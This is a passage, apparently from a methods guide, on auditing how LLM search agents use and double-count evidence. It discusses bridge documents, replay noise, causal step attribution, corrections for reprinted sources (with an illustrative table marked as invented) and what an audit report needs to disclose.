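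*Bridge Evidence*, from July 2026, measured total effects on a large scale. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. The experimenters deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They scored the document's causal usefulness by combining the changes in the quality of the final answer, the results of the next query, and the number of turns. They also gave each document to a separate reader with no search history and measured how much it improved that reader's answer.

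The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 across 23,322 observations. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor didn't mention her party, so it was useless to the separate reader, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search. The study calls such documents bridge evidence. By its measures, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but not the reader. In a second comparison, which used search engine scores instead of the reader, the share was 27.2%.

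Names seem to be part of the explanation. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, about four times as often as names found only in irrelevant documents.

The 35.7% figure needs caution because only 3.3% of the documents helped the reader, so nearly every document that helped the agent had to count as a bridge. The experimenters acknowledge this, and they withdraw an apparent finding that bridges mattered more in longer searches, because their scoring method alone could produce that trend. Some of the apparent bridges may also be chance differences between runs, since the experimenters ran no replays with nothing deleted, and deleting a document left the final answer very slightly better on average. The near-zero correlation is still a good reason not to judge a document's role in a search by its content alone.

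*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much single words in a model's reasoning affected its answer. Two identical reruns disagreed on 9 to 23% of the estimates, counting changes to or from zero. An auditor should therefore replay each search several times without deleting anything, and compare the effect of a deletion with the variation among those replays.

Replays can also make a harmless step look like the cause. Rerunning an agent from its first search also reruns every later choice, so the outcome may improve even if the first search was harmless. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes attributing the outcome to the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes it. If redoing the first or second search removes an unjustified rise but redoing the third does not, the second is the likely cause. The rule identified the right step in a simulated three-step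 example, which is encouraging, though the example is much simpler than a real search.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the cause. If irrelevant text moves credences, the developer can filter the results before the model reads them. If the tool's description moves them, the developer can rewrite it. If the model's queries are one-sided, the developer can add a second search for opposing evidence. If the model gives its prior too little weight, ordinary software can combine the prior with an estimated likelihood ratio. Further training may help with several of these faults. If the problem is copies, the developer can remove them with software or instruct the model to count each source once, though that instruction can harm a model that already weighs its sources well.

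Subtracting 1.30 from every answer would be a poor correction for the audited model. That figure is an average, and the model may overcount some stories by much more and others not at all.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* recommends that developers adopt an instruction only if the whole interval for the improvement in Brier score lies above a margin that reflects the instruction's drawbacks. The model's original error also limits the possible gain. For claims whose probability the model raises from 0.30 to 0.83 after three reprints, no correction can improve the expected Brier score by more than the squared difference between 0.83 and 0.56, which is about 0.07.

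The auditor then reruns the audit on fresh claims, preferably about other drugs. If the developer tries five corrections that all do nothing, and the standard error is 0.07, the best one will still seem to reduce the overcounting by about 0.08 by chance. A correction can also create a new fault that the original arms don't reveal, so the rerun needs an arm with three independent reports, which justify a shift of 3.30. These invented results come from 120 new claims.

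| Correction | One report (should be 1.10) | Three reprints (should be 1.10) | Three independent reports (should be 3.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 2.35 | 3.25 |
| A warning that articles may share a source | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Software that removes copies | 1.09 | 1.14 | 3.22 |

The developer should choose the software over the warning, because the warning makes the model discard most of the independent evidence. The two look equally good if the developer tests them only on the reprints.

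Even a small change to the prompt is a reason to repeat the audit. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* reran Claude Haiku 5.5 with a different answer sentence, and the number of exactly correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The second run was also later, so the new sentence may not explain the whole drop. The paper recommends rerunning archived cases regularly to catch unannounced changes to the model.

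### What the audit report must disclose

Another team can repeat the audit only if the report includes:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and the sampling and reasoning settings;
- every prompt and tool description, and how often the model called the tool;
- all 120 claims, where each came from, and any claims the auditor dropped;
- the search queries and the full documents, with their order, dates and source labels;
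- the likelihood ratio for each report and how the auditor estimated it;
- the limits and main comparisons chosen in advance, and every correction tried;
- the raw answers from every arm, including repeats and failures, with the analysis code.

Existing standards cover part of this list. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the version, date and settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, also covers tools, surrounding software and resource limits.

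How often a model calls a tool matters because a change in the prompt's wording can stop it from using the tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Qwen3-8B was asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule. It called the tool under four of five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already included the tool's report, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

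Publishing the likelihood ratios lets readers see which conclusions depend on them. If another team thinks the report's ratio should be 2 instead of 3, the justified shift falls to 0.69, which would mean the model gave a single report too much weight. The finding about copies doesn't change, because three reprints should have the same effect as one report whatever the ratio is.

Raw answers matter because the model may become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study could no longer be queried.

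A second team may get different answers even from the same model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue that a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results. If nothing has changed and each team's average shift has a standard error of 0.07, the two averages will differ by more than about 0.2 only 5% of the time. So if the first team measured 2.40 for the three reprints and the second measured 2.25, the second team would have replicated the result.
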